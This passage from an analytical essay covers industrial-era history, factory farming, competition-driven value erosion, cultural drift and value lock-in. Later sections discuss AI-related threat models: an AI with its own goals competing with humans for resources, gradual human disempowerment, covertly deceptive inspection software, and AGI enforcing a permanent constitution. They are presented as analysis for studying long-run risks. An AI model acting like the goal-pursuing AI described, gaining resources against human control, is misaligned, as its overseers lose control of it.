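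Mechanized spinning increased demand for raw cotton, and Britain's imports rose from about 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. The cotton that grew best across most of the American South had sticky seeds, and a person could clean only about a pound of it a day by hand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 could clean about 50 pounds a day. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. As Acemoglu and Johnson point out, some economic histories celebrate this expansion without mentioning slavery.

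The cotton gin saved labor, but planters still needed people to plant, hoe and pick, so it increased the total demand for workers, just as spinning machines had increased demand for weavers. Weavers earned more because they sold their own labor, whereas the higher price for enslaved workers went to the slaveholders who sold them.

The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 0.7 million in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, so most of the growth came from births. Cotton made slavery profitable across a vast new region, though it did not cause all of those births. Slaveholders moved or sold about a million people from older states such as Virginia to the cotton states, often separating parents from their children. Without cotton, slavery might have declined along with tobacco farming, although planters might have found another crop,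 as planters in Brazil did with coffee. By the values almost everyone now holds, the expansion of slavery was a much greater wrong than the collapse of the weavers' wages.

Some historians think the same industrial economy later helped to end slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that British manufacturers who wanted free trade turned against the protected sugar colonies, where enslaved people did the work. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that those colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so Britain gave up something valuable. In the United States, the price of enslaved people was near its peak in 1860, which also counts against the idea that slavery ended because it was no longer profitable.

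Industry helped the North win the Civil War. The Union had about nine tenths of the country's manufacturing, so it could arm and move its soldiers far more easily than the Confederacy. About 180,000 Black soldiers, many of whom had escaped from slavery, also fought for the Union. But demand from cotton mills had given slaveholders their strongest reason to fight. Because industrial wealth strengthened both sides and it took a war to free four million enslaved people, it remains unclear whether abolition was inevitable.

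### Why most people eventually gained

New technology brought some of the gains directly. Smallpox vaccination saved children whether or not their parents could vote. Technology also created new kinds of work, which Acemoglu and Johnson think became widespread only after about 1850. Their argument depends on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose 10 tailors sew 100 shirts a day and an eleventh would sew another 10. An employer will pay the eleventh up to the value of 10 shirts. Then machines allow 2 workers to make 200 shirts a day, and a third would add only 1. Output per worker has risen from 10 shirts to 100, but the most an employer will pay for another worker has fallen from the value of 10 shirts to the value of 1. Wages recover only if there is other work where an extra worker adds a lot.

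The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later, after the weavers' wages had collapsed, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor." If technology and the labor market fully explained the later gains, people whom no employer needed would earn nothing from their work. They could still enjoy cheap goods and new medicines if they owned property or received money from someone who did.

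Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers also needed political power. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In 1819 soldiers in Manchester broke up a demonstration by perhaps 60,000 people demanding reform. Over the following decades, Parliament restricted child labor, legalized unions and extended the vote. Some of the men in Humphries's study believed that the factory laws had saved them from physical collapse. But politics explains shorter hours and cleaner water better than it explains the first rise in wages. Employers had little reason to shorten hours or clean the water on their own, while wages began to rise by the 1840s, when most working men still could not vote.

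If political struggle explains the gains, people could keep them after their work lost its value, as long as they kept their rights. That would be harder than it was in the nineteenth century, because strikes put pressure on employers only when employers need the strikers. People would have to rely on votes, courts and the loyalty of the police and army.

Another possibility is that states and firms treated people better because educated citizens had become more useful. Factories and offices needed clerks and mechanics, and armies needed soldiers who could read orders. In 1870, when W. E. Forster introduced the bill that created England's national system of elementary schools, he told Parliament that the country's industrial prosperity depended on elementary education. France made schooling compulsory in 1882, eleven years after it lost a war to Prussia, where compulsory schooling was much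 older. But Forster also said that men who had just gained the vote needed an education, so his speech supports the political explanation as well.

Being useful is not enough to protect people. Enslaved cotton pickers were extremely useful to their owners, as child workers were to mill owners. Humphries warns that growth can increase child labor when production relies on children and income is very unequal. Usefulness helps people when employers and rulers gain more from free, educated workers than from coerced ones, or when workers can refuse to cooperate.

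This explanation has the bleakest implications, because if nobody needed people's work, firms would have no reason to want them educated, and governments would have less reason to keep them healthy or content. Today's pensioners are a partial counterexample, since rich countries spend heavily on people who have stopped working. But pensioners vote, have children who work, and paid taxes for decades. Their treatment is better evidence that political rights matter than that governments are generous to people they don't need.

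Each explanation probably accounts for part of what happened. New kinds of work are the most likely cause of the rise in wages, reform did more to improve working conditions, and both politics and the demand for skills helped expand schooling. Employers still needed most people's work throughout this period, so the industrial revolution is an uncertain guide to the effects of AI.

### Industrial animal farming

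Wages and life expectancy measure only how humans fared, but industrialization also changed how people raise animals. Farmers once found it hard to keep chickens indoors all year, because chickens without sunlight lack vitamin D and develop weak legs. In the 1920s farmers began adding the vitamin to feed, which let them raise large flocks in closed sheds. Breeders then developed chickens that grew much faster. At eight weeks old, a typical meat chicken of the early 2000s weighed more than four times as much as one of a 1950s breed. Many of these fast-growing chickens have trouble walking.

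According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered about 7 billion chickens in 1961 and now slaughter more than 70 billion a year. The human population grew less than threefold over the same period. Demand for chickens did not protect them, because they cannot refuse to cooperate or vote.

This changes little for someone who thinks only humans matter for their own sake. They would weigh the benefit of cheap meat against pollution and the spread of drug-resistant bacteria. Someone who thinks killing animals for food is always wrong will see a very old wrong committed on a far larger scale, and may conclude that no gain to humans could make up for it.

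Anyone who adds up the wellbeing of humans and animals has to decide how much an animal's suffering counts. Suppose industrialization made life better by 10 units a year for each of 8 billion people, a gain of 80 billion units. Suppose also that 20 billion animals live on industrial farms at any one time. If each animal's life counts as minus 4 units a year, the animals' suffering cancels the whole human gain. At minus 1 unit, three quarters of the gain remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously the possibility that the whole gain is cancelled, while many people would give a chicken's suffering far less weight.

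A person who accepts the higher figure can still value all the later gains in the table. Vaccines, schools and elections do not depend on crowded chicken sheds, so a rich country could close the sheds and keep these gains. The harm to animals is therefore a stronger objection to how people have used industrial wealth than to industrialization itself.

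## How competition can remove what people value

A farmer who gives his hens room to walk usually has to charge more for eggs than a neighbor who keeps hens in cages. If shoppers buy the cheaper eggs, the neighbor earns more and may eventually buy the first farm. Cages can become the norm even if both farmers are fond of hens. Dafoe calls this kind of loss value erosion. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies.

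The argument that competition could do this to most of what people value has three premises:

1. Some of the things people value reduce their competitive strength.
2. People, firms and countries that give those things up gain ground on those that keep them.
3. Nothing stops the process.

If all three hold for long enough, the valued things shrink to a small part of the world or vanish.

The first premise is narrower than it may seem. Competition will preserve an hour's rest if it makes a worker productive enough to make up for the lost time, but it threatens rest she takes only because she enjoys it. Assadi points out that being good and being competitive are different properties, though they may often go together. His term "evolutionary future" doesn't imply that the result is bad, since a world that almost no one would have chosen might still turn out to be good.

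### A one-point difference in growth

Suppose two groups, the savers and the spenders, each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 3% a year on it. The savers reinvest everything. The spenders spend a third of their earnings on festivals and long holidays, so their wealth grows by 2% a year.

| Years | Savers' wealth | Spenders' wealth | Spenders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
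| 100 | 1,922 | 724 | 27% |
| 500 | 262 million | 2 million | 0.8% |

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group can run out of resources and die out, or it can survive, even without shrinking, while its share of the world keeps falling. He counts both as disasters, because the winners use up space and sunlight that could have supported better lives. Someone who mainly wants people to live well might be content with the spenders' future, since after 500 years they are 20,000 times as rich as when they started.

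But the spenders may not be able to keep what they have. With less than 1% of the world's wealth, they would depend on the savers' willingness to respect their property. And if the two groups are competing for something that cannot grow, such as land, the spenders will have less of it as their share falls. Spenders who began with 100 of 200 square miles would have 55 after one century and 1.5 after five centuries.

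Few practices keep the same advantage for 500 years in the modern world. While technology changes quickly, a practice can stop being useful before it has spread far. Societies can also survive some uncompetitive choices. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than coal, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive, but they have not lost their independence over it. He doubts that societies will always have this freedom. If technology eventually stops changing, even a practice with a small advantage will have time to spread. And if Hanson is right that the present is a brief "dream time" of wealth between two long ages of subsistence, later people will have less to spare for anything that does not help them survive.

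### Competition between states

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society regardless of what people want. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject it. When they look closely at how an invention such as the bicycle came about, they find people arguing over its design rather than an irresistible force. Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on this dispute, told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study day-to-day decisions tend to conclude that people chose their technology, while those who study whole centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen.

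He thinks both can be right, and compares them to scientists who study water. One notices that wind makes ripples, and another that rocks make waves. They would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who finds that the water rises when the Moon is overhead, even if she can't yet explain why.

Dafoe attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. Within a community, people can adopt or refuse a tool for any reason. But a community that refuses something useful may lose trade or territory to one that accepts it. Leaders usually see the danger and adopt the technology before that happens, so this pressure can be strong even when wars are rare. It is also hard to detect, because a government that buys a new weapon may be responding to a threat or may simply like weapons.

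Japan is his clearest case. For more than two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out and tightly controlled gun-making, which helped preserve a society with samurai at the top. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He told them he would return with more ships. Fifteen years later the old regime had fallen, and the new government was sending people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry.

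Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks throughout the period, so Dafoe exaggerates when he says that the Japanese lost the technology of firearms. But the guns improved very little and were no defence against steamships. The case also shows how long a natural barrier can protect a country from competition. A kingdom on the Asian steppe that neglected its weapons would probably not have lasted two hundred years.

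His British example is weaker. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, he says Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local democracy, until the cost became too high around the Second World War. But Parliament had already created a national grid in 1926, in peacetime, so cheaper electricity seems to have mattered more than war.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, likewise argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed its adoption when states compete harder. *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies differed in surprising ways, and takes them as some evidence that more paths are workable than people assume. Both could be true, since competition can rule out the weakest options and still leave many others. Dafoe himself says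 that military competition has declined greatly. Britain, for example, has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbors, so it does not have to plan its housing around the danger of invasion.

### Losing leisure and losing consciousness

Bostrom considered what might be left if competition removed everything that did not help anyone compete. He imagined uploads, which are human minds running on computers after detailed brain scans. Because an upload could copy itself almost instantly, the population might double in days, far faster than any economy could grow, and uploads would fall into a Malthusian condition, with incomes near subsistence. A government that promised each upload a minimum income but let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. Under these conditions, an upload with an expensive hobby would be at a serious disadvantage.

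In his first scenario, uploads gradually hire out parts of their own thinking. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, and later rents others to handle language and make decisions about its personal life. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own sweaters, but they get less done and over time lose out to the others. The economy might end up consisting of specialized modules, with no complete minds and perhaps nothing conscious. It could have enormous wealth and advanced machines but nobody to enjoy them, so by almost anyone's current values, everything worth having would be gone.

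Competition could remove consciousness only if an economy can function without it. Bostrom allows that the most efficient set of abilities might be about as large as a human mind's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that consciousness comes with any system that can model itself and reflect on what it is doing. Nobody knows whether this is true, but if it is, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing useful abilities.

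In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are conscious but never stop working. They spend their lives on dull tasks "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure," and have no use for jokes, friendship or music. This scenario is easier to believe because it requires only that minds with no wish to play get more done than minds that like to play. Among humans that is often false, since tired and lonely people make mistakes, but engineers who could edit minds might remove tiredness and loneliness.

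Bostrom cannot rule out that fun would survive as a way of showing off, but he gives several reasons to doubt it. People throw parties and write poems partly to display their health, wealth or wit, just as a peacock's tail shows that he is fit enough to carry it. Much display in nature serves to attract a mate, however, and software could reproduce without one. An inspector could also check a mind's abilities directly, which would make displaying them unnecessary. And some displays are not worth preserving, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

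Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect uploads who wanted to keep their leisure, even though they could pay for it. More productive rivals might rob them, or persuade governments to write unfair laws. The uploads' own descendants might stop caring about leisure. Even if a million people today all want playful minds to exist in the distant future, they might all decline to pay for it, because each can reason that one contribution will make no difference.

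He therefore proposes changing what is profitable, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing whole minds. In the earlier example, a yearly tax of 0.5% on the savers' wealth, paid to the spenders, would make both groups grow at 2.5% and keep their shares equal. But if only one country collects this tax, and a rival that starts out equally rich grows at 3%, the country with the tax will have about 8% of their combined wealth after 500 years. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. A singleton might be a democracy, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

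### Races nobody wants and rivals who like racing

Some competition leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two countries each spend 10% of their income on weapons, although both would be just as safe if each spent 2%. Neither dares to cut its spending alone, but both would welcome a treaty they could trust. Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum. He is fairly hopeful about them, because coordination would benefit every side and better technology may make promises easier to check. Negotiators may still fail, as they often have with arms control.

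The savers and spenders have a different problem, since the savers may be happy with how things are going. The spenders could copy them by postponing their festivals and reinvesting everything. After 500 years, they would still own half of all the wealth, about 131 times as much as if they had spent along the way. Many generations would go without festivals, but their descendants could hold far more of them.

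The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can always use something like their rivals' strategies for gaining influence, and so have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from game theory, where it describes a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, to a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an AI with its own goals controls 1%. He cites an argument by Jessica Taylor that if the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, so the humans together would keep 99%.

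Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false, and his main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose the savers are locusts. The spenders copy them for 500 years and keep half the wealth, but then they start their festivals and their growth drops back to 2%. The savers carry on as before, and a hundred years later the spenders' share is down to 27%. No treaty would help, because the savers want only to grow. Postponement saves the spenders only if, by the time they start spending, competition has ended or they have become strong enough to protect what they own.

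Nobody today is a locust in this pure sense, and Carlsmith admits he picked the values that make the problem hardest. But competition may favor similar values. A business owner who wants money for its own sake will keep expanding after a rival has sold their company and retired. If children tend to learn their parents' ambitions, that attitude will become slightly more common with each generation.

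Less exotic rivals can have an advantage too. A government that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies well, and a country that checks whether its methods cause suffering may fall behind one that doesn't. Sometimes copying the winner would mean giving up what the loser wanted to protect. If a new form of slavery were the most productive system, for example, a free country could not protect freedom by adopting it. A treaty might still work in such cases if the less scrupulous side wants something else.

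Carlsmith also distinguishes between labor, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a guard to protect a child, the guard supplies the labor, the parent's love directs it, and the child is what the parent values. The child can be helpless as long as the guard is strong. Carlsmith expects AI to become better than people at nearly every job, but he does not think human values must therefore lose, because AI systems could supply the labor, competing on people's behalf and handing over what they gain. People would still have to keep control of those systems, and those who worry about gradual disempowerment question whether they could. People would also have to spend resources protecting fragile human bodies, which some of their rivals would not need to do.

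### Three ways out

A world government is the most obvious of Assadi's three ways to avoid an evolutionary future, because it could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that almost nobody wants. No state has ever ruled everyone, though political units have grown from bands to empires, which might suggest that one eventually will. A world government might arise by agreement, although today's international bodies mostly rely on rewards and mild penalties. It might also arise by conquest. Assadi notes that a burst of growth like Britain's after 1800 could take a country from 15% of world output to perhaps 95%, and that a nuclear power might not need such growth if it alone learned to block missiles. The government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could resume with most of the earth's habitable future still to come.

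Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey protected their stocks by limiting the number of licenses and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots, and each boat moved along by one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the system themselves. Countries have similarly coordinated to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

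Cooperation is harder when states fear each other. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by splitting the territory 60–40, but the stronger country might then use its gains to demand more. Assadi considers several remedies, including money held in escrow, reliable lie detectors and robots that rivals build together to enforce their treaties. He also urges caution about the robots, citing a 2015 programming contest that asked people to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly accept fake warheads as real ones. The winning entry needed only a very small amount of nuclear material to do this.

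A society with a strong enough defense would not need anyone else's agreement. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could go on foraging for thousands of years because no farmers could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which could protect their inhabitants in the same way. The spenders could then hold their festivals safely, if they still wanted to by then.

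### Estimating the chance

Assadi combines the three ways out into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He does not argue for particular numbers. If the three probabilities were, for example, 70%, 60% and 50%, their product would be 21%. A 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first would lower that to about 17%.

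Assadi concludes that to be very confident that humanity will choose its future, one would have to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. That is correct, but moderate confidence in each condition is enough to produce that overall confidence. If each has a 63% chance of arising when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is only 5%. However, estimating each chance without regard to the others and then multiplying would be a mistake, because the failures can share a cause. If there is no world government because states do not trust each other, they will probably struggle to make treaties too.

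The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if none of the three conditions holds, which is doubtful. Competition could stay as weak as it is between most rich countries today, or it could happen to favor roughly what people would have chosen anyway. Bostrom describes another way to avoid such a future, in which a general war breaks out and some of the agents who value leisure join the winning side. If advanced minds could bind themselves to an alliance permanently, these agents would be safe afterwards. He treats such an alliance as a kind of singleton formed through war, so it partly overlaps with Assadi's first two conditions.

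If there is a 40% chance that something else prevents an evolutionary future when all three conditions are missing, the 21% in the example falls to about 13%. But a world government might do nothing about competition, or forbid the wrong things. If that leaves a 10% chance of an evolutionary future in the remaining 79% of cases, it adds about 8 points and brings the total back to about 21%. The two corrections cancel only because of the numbers chosen here. With the first correction, 21% is no longer a lower bound, and the answer depends on how much competition people could withstand without any of Assadi's safeguards. The history of Tokugawa Japan suggests that they could withstand it for a while, but not forever.

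### Whether a competitive future would be bad

Competition has often rewarded cooperation. Single cells gave rise to animals made of trillions of cells, and small bands gave way to cities and then to countries that trade across the world. Firms that cheat their customers tend to lose them. On this view, the second premise of the erosion argument is often backwards, because people who give up honesty or kindness make worse partners and become less competitive.

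Competition can favor values that help a group work together, but this offers little to anyone who has nothing to contribute. An army may treat its own soldiers very well and still burn villages. Larger units can also be bad for their members. Most cells in an animal's body will never pass on their genes to the next generation, and many subjects of the first empires were less free than foragers. So even if competition favors cooperation, it matters who is cooperating and whether weak or unproductive people are included.

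Hanson goes further and argues that even a fiercely competitive future could be worth having. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of "ems", emulated human minds much like Bostrom's uploads. Because copying an em is cheap, wages fall to about the cost of running one, and ems spend most of their waking time at work. But Hanson expects most of them to be copies of a few hundred very able people who enjoy their work. Ems need never be hungry or sick. He thinks they would find their lives meaningful, as most poor people in history presumably did.

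Dafoe reads the same scenario as the loss of most value that is not adapted to market competition. The economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't copy the most docile workaholics they could find and motivate them with threats of pain. Hanson has a fair reply, which is that skilled workers do their best work when they are not afraid. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that minds in such an economy would stay as human as Hanson expects, and this objection is harder to answer. Hanson's ems keep their friendships and jokes because they are copies of people, but once engineers learned to edit them, competition would favor whichever edits raised output.

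Even if ems stayed human, people would disagree about whether their world was an improvement, as they do about farming. On the total view, a trillion ems with modest lives could outweigh far fewer people with very good ones, while a critical-level view could rank the ems' world below an empty one. Someone who cares mainly about leisure and family life would reject the ems' world however many ems there were.

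### The dangers of the remedies

A power strong enough to stop competition worldwide could also oppress everyone. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable. East Germans could see on West German television that people across the border lived better. Under a single world government, nobody would have such a comparison, and the rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Hanson adds that a world government with no competitors might slowly decay, as old firms and legal systems often do.

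Bostrom recognizes that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent, but replies that it could also be democratic and might interfere very little in daily life. Even a minimal singleton, though, would need the power to stop anyone from building a rival, and a later ruler could use that power for other ends. Controlling locusts would be especially dangerous, because someone would have to decide which values were too competitive to allow.

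Suppose a world government would cut the chance of value erosion from 20% to 5% but raise the chance of lasting global tyranny from 2% to 15%. The total chance of disaster would fall only from 22% to 20%. If tyranny is even one and a half times as bad as erosion, creating the government would make the expected outcome worse. These figures are invented, but anyone who recommends a world government needs some view of the real ones.

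Assadi also doubts that people can do much about value erosion. The risk is greatest if competition matters far more than anyone's decisions, and in that case a decision to prevent value erosion will probably achieve little. He suspects that agreements among many powers are more promising than a world government. Such agreements can be narrow. The European Union has banned the old type of small, bare hen cage since 2012, so a farmer there no longer loses business to a neighbor who uses one. However, farmers outside the Union may still sell eggs from caged hens in its shops and take business from him.

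## How values can drift or become fixed

A society can lose what it values even when it faces no competition. Suppose people in a mountain town have always given any traveler a meal and a bed. If the families that do this go broke and sell their houses to families that don't, competition has removed the custom, as in value erosion. But the custom could also disappear in a town so rich that nobody notices the cost.

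Values can change through cultural drift, Hanson's term for change in norms and values that selection between cultures no longer corrects. Young people in the town might come to think it more polite to leave strangers alone. The town does well either way, so nothing reverses the change. A value can also decay, when people keep professing it but act on it less and less. The townspeople might still hold a banquet every year to celebrate their hospitality, but with no travelers there.

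Lock-in is the opposite problem, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. If the town's founders required hospitality and made the rule impossible to repeal, the town would have to admit visitors even during a plague.

A family that revived the old custom would lose its house under value erosion, whereas under drift it could easily afford the custom but would no longer want it. The treaties and taxes that might stop erosion would therefore do little about drift, because they help people keep what they still want.

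### Fewer cultures and weaker selection

In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says he came to cultural drift by studying falling birth rates. He traced them to about half a dozen cultural trends and wondered why so many trends lowered birth rates at once. He concluded that humanity had broken the process that used to weed out harmful norms.

People copy most of what they do from others, and groups with useful habits tend to grow. Hanson separates habits that one person can change from norms that a whole group has to share. A cook can try a new recipe, which her neighbors can copy if it is good, but she cannot try a new marriage law by herself. Shared norms improve mainly when cultures with better ones outgrow or absorb cultures with worse ones. Hanson thinks this competition between cultures matters more than most people expect. He points out that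 more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats such as coral reefs and rainforests, which hold many small species, than from large open ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones.

He compares the process to driving. A car stays on the road if the road bends gently and the driver can see it and steer in time. He lists four conditions for cultures and thinks all of them have worsened since 1700.

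| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each of about 1,000 people | One or two hundred national cultures, with a single elite culture across them |
| Fate of a culture with harmful norms | War, famine or disease often finished it, and its neighbors absorbed the rest | It hardly ever dies |
| Change in outside conditions | The world economy doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
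| Change in norms from within | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists and young people change norms within a generation |

The number of cultures matters because nobody knows in advance which norms will succeed under new conditions. Suppose each culture has a 1% chance of having the right norm. Among 100,000 cultures, about 1,000 will have it and can grow. With only 100 cultures, the chance that none has it is 37%, and with a single world culture it is 99%. Hanson argues that harmful norms will accumulate if cultures are few, norms change quickly, and bad norms rarely ruin anyone.

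Hanson's main example is low birth rates. In 1700, a culture whose members had too few children would soon have lost its fields to its neighbors. Now the norm of having few children has spread across most of the rich world, and few neighbors with higher birth rates are left. Hanson expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop in 50 to 100 years, because in standard growth models the supply of new ideas depends on the number of people. Over the following centuries, insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and Haredi Jews, would repopulate the earth. If the roughly 400,000 Amish kept doubling every 20 years, they would number 8 billion in just under 290 years.

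That projection assumes nobody leaves and nothing else changes for three centuries. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by Hanson's interviewer, calls the forecast about innovation the weakest part of the argument. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, wrote that his own results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson admits that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts it will come in time. That doubt is hard to share, given how fast AI has been improving.

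Cultures can also correct themselves without dying, by copying others. The same essay suggests that by 1870 governments everywhere were copying Britain because Britain was winning. A country today can copy its neighbor's schools or pension rules. But copying works only if somebody has tried something different, so this objection weakens Hanson's worry about weak selection more than it weakens his worry about variety.

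### Maladaptive by whose standard

Hanson calls a norm maladaptive if it makes the culture that holds it less likely to last. This standard differs from current values. If cultures that beat their children grew faster than gentle ones, gentleness would be maladaptive.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal Western culture, selection is working as it should. Hanson is troubled by outcomes such as a less liberal world and centuries with little innovation, which are losses by the values of his own culture. The essay puts the worry more simply, without a theory of cultural evolution: liberal cultures have few children, illiberal ones have many, and a liberal should regret the result.

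*Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that the reasoning may be circular. People want to shield parts of their culture from selection, and that wish is supposedly killing the culture. But whether a culture will last is a factual question, and its members can care about the answer without thinking that survival makes a culture good. Parents who value gentleness have a reason to hope that gentle societies still exist in 200 years, but no reason to give up gentleness merely so that their society survives.

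The word "drift" is also questionable, because it suggests aimless wandering. For *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each change as a move toward forager ways, toward farmer ways, or neither. If change were aimless, about 50% of the changes that fitted either side would run toward foragers. The share was 37% between 1400 and 1726, 59% in the next century, 65% in the one after that, and 89% in the century to 2026.

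This is weak evidence, since the models both picked and scored the examples, and their training data probably included Hanson's earlier posts on the subject. It fits his older view that people return to forager habits as they get richer. If that is right, values move in a fairly predictable direction once selection weakens. One such change is a growing dislike of political hierarchy. Most people today would welcome it, but a change that is an improvement by current values can still shorten the life of the culture that adopts it.

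### When a number replaces a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes another way to lose a value without being outcompeted. Friends of one of his relatives went on a long European vacation wearing step counters, and they skipped the opera and canceled dinners because they had not walked enough. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Value capture, in his definition, has three conditions:

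1. A person or group has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out.
2. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of a value, often as a number.
3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

His main example is the U.S. News & World Report ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, applicants had to find out what each school emphasized, such as legal research, corporate work, or serving poor communities, and choosing one made them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The ranking depends mostly on the grades and test scores of new students and on how many graduates find jobs. Once it appeared, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Someone who had hoped to defend immigrants might now turn down the school with the best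 immigration clinic for one ranked ten places higher.

The schools also changed, but for a different reason. A school that put its local community first fell in the ranking and lost donors and applicants, so most schools gave up their separate missions. Their administrators may have kept their old values but been unable to act on them, which is value erosion. Employers' interest in rankings explains only part of the change in the students. There was less outside pressure in the case of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments became intensely concerned with their scores even though no concrete reward depended on them.

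Nguyen accepts the use of numbers as tools. Someone who counts her steps for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier, and throws the counter away if she doesn't is still judging the number by her own values. He also describes a less visible kind of capture, in which a scholar still sincerely says she cares about truth but judges her papers by their citation counts. A survey of her values would not detect this form of decay.

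### How values could become permanent

So far, values have rarely stayed the same for long. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this could change within the lifetimes of people alive today. He uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. If ten sets of values each had a fair chance of shaping the far future last year and only two do now, lock-in has happened, even if people keep switching between the two. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have gone another way, last for much of civilization's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse.

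MacAskill thinks rulers have failed to make their values permanent because they die, cannot control what their successors want, and run into surprises. AGI could remove all of these obstacles. A government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to understand and enforce that constitution, and build every police and military robot to obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. The AGIs in daily use would learn and change over the centuries, so the government would sometimes start up an original copy to check their loyalty. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would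 do.

Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copies his own mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. People might also be able to choose what the next generation will want. A dictator with that power would have little need for secret police, since every citizen would sincerely approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, parents could make the morals of their time permanent by giving their children their own opinions. If moral progress depends on young people growing up without their parents' prejudices, this would end it.

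Early claims on resources could also have lasting effects. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first may keep them indefinitely. A first-come rule would favor the most powerful group at the time, and an auction would favor the richest. MacAskill thinks groups could claim star systems surprisingly soon after AGI, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

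A government could last a million years without planning that far ahead. If it can secure itself for 10 years, it may use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of failure changes from one step to the next. With a 90% chance of success at every step, the government has a 48% chance of surviving seven steps, or 1,270 years, and a 17% chance of surviving 17 steps, or 1.3 million years. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves with each step, it has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

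The usual objection to the idea that values could become fixed is that history has always been in flux. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. This comparison shows that flux can end, but it isn't evidence that history works the same way. MacAskill also concedes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

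The machine-enforced constitution also has a weakness, because after 1,000 years judges would face questions that its drafters never imagined. A fresh copy of the original AGI would know about the new world only what others told it, so whoever briefed the copy could influence its rulings. The drafters could write rules for handling new cases, but those rules would also need interpreting.

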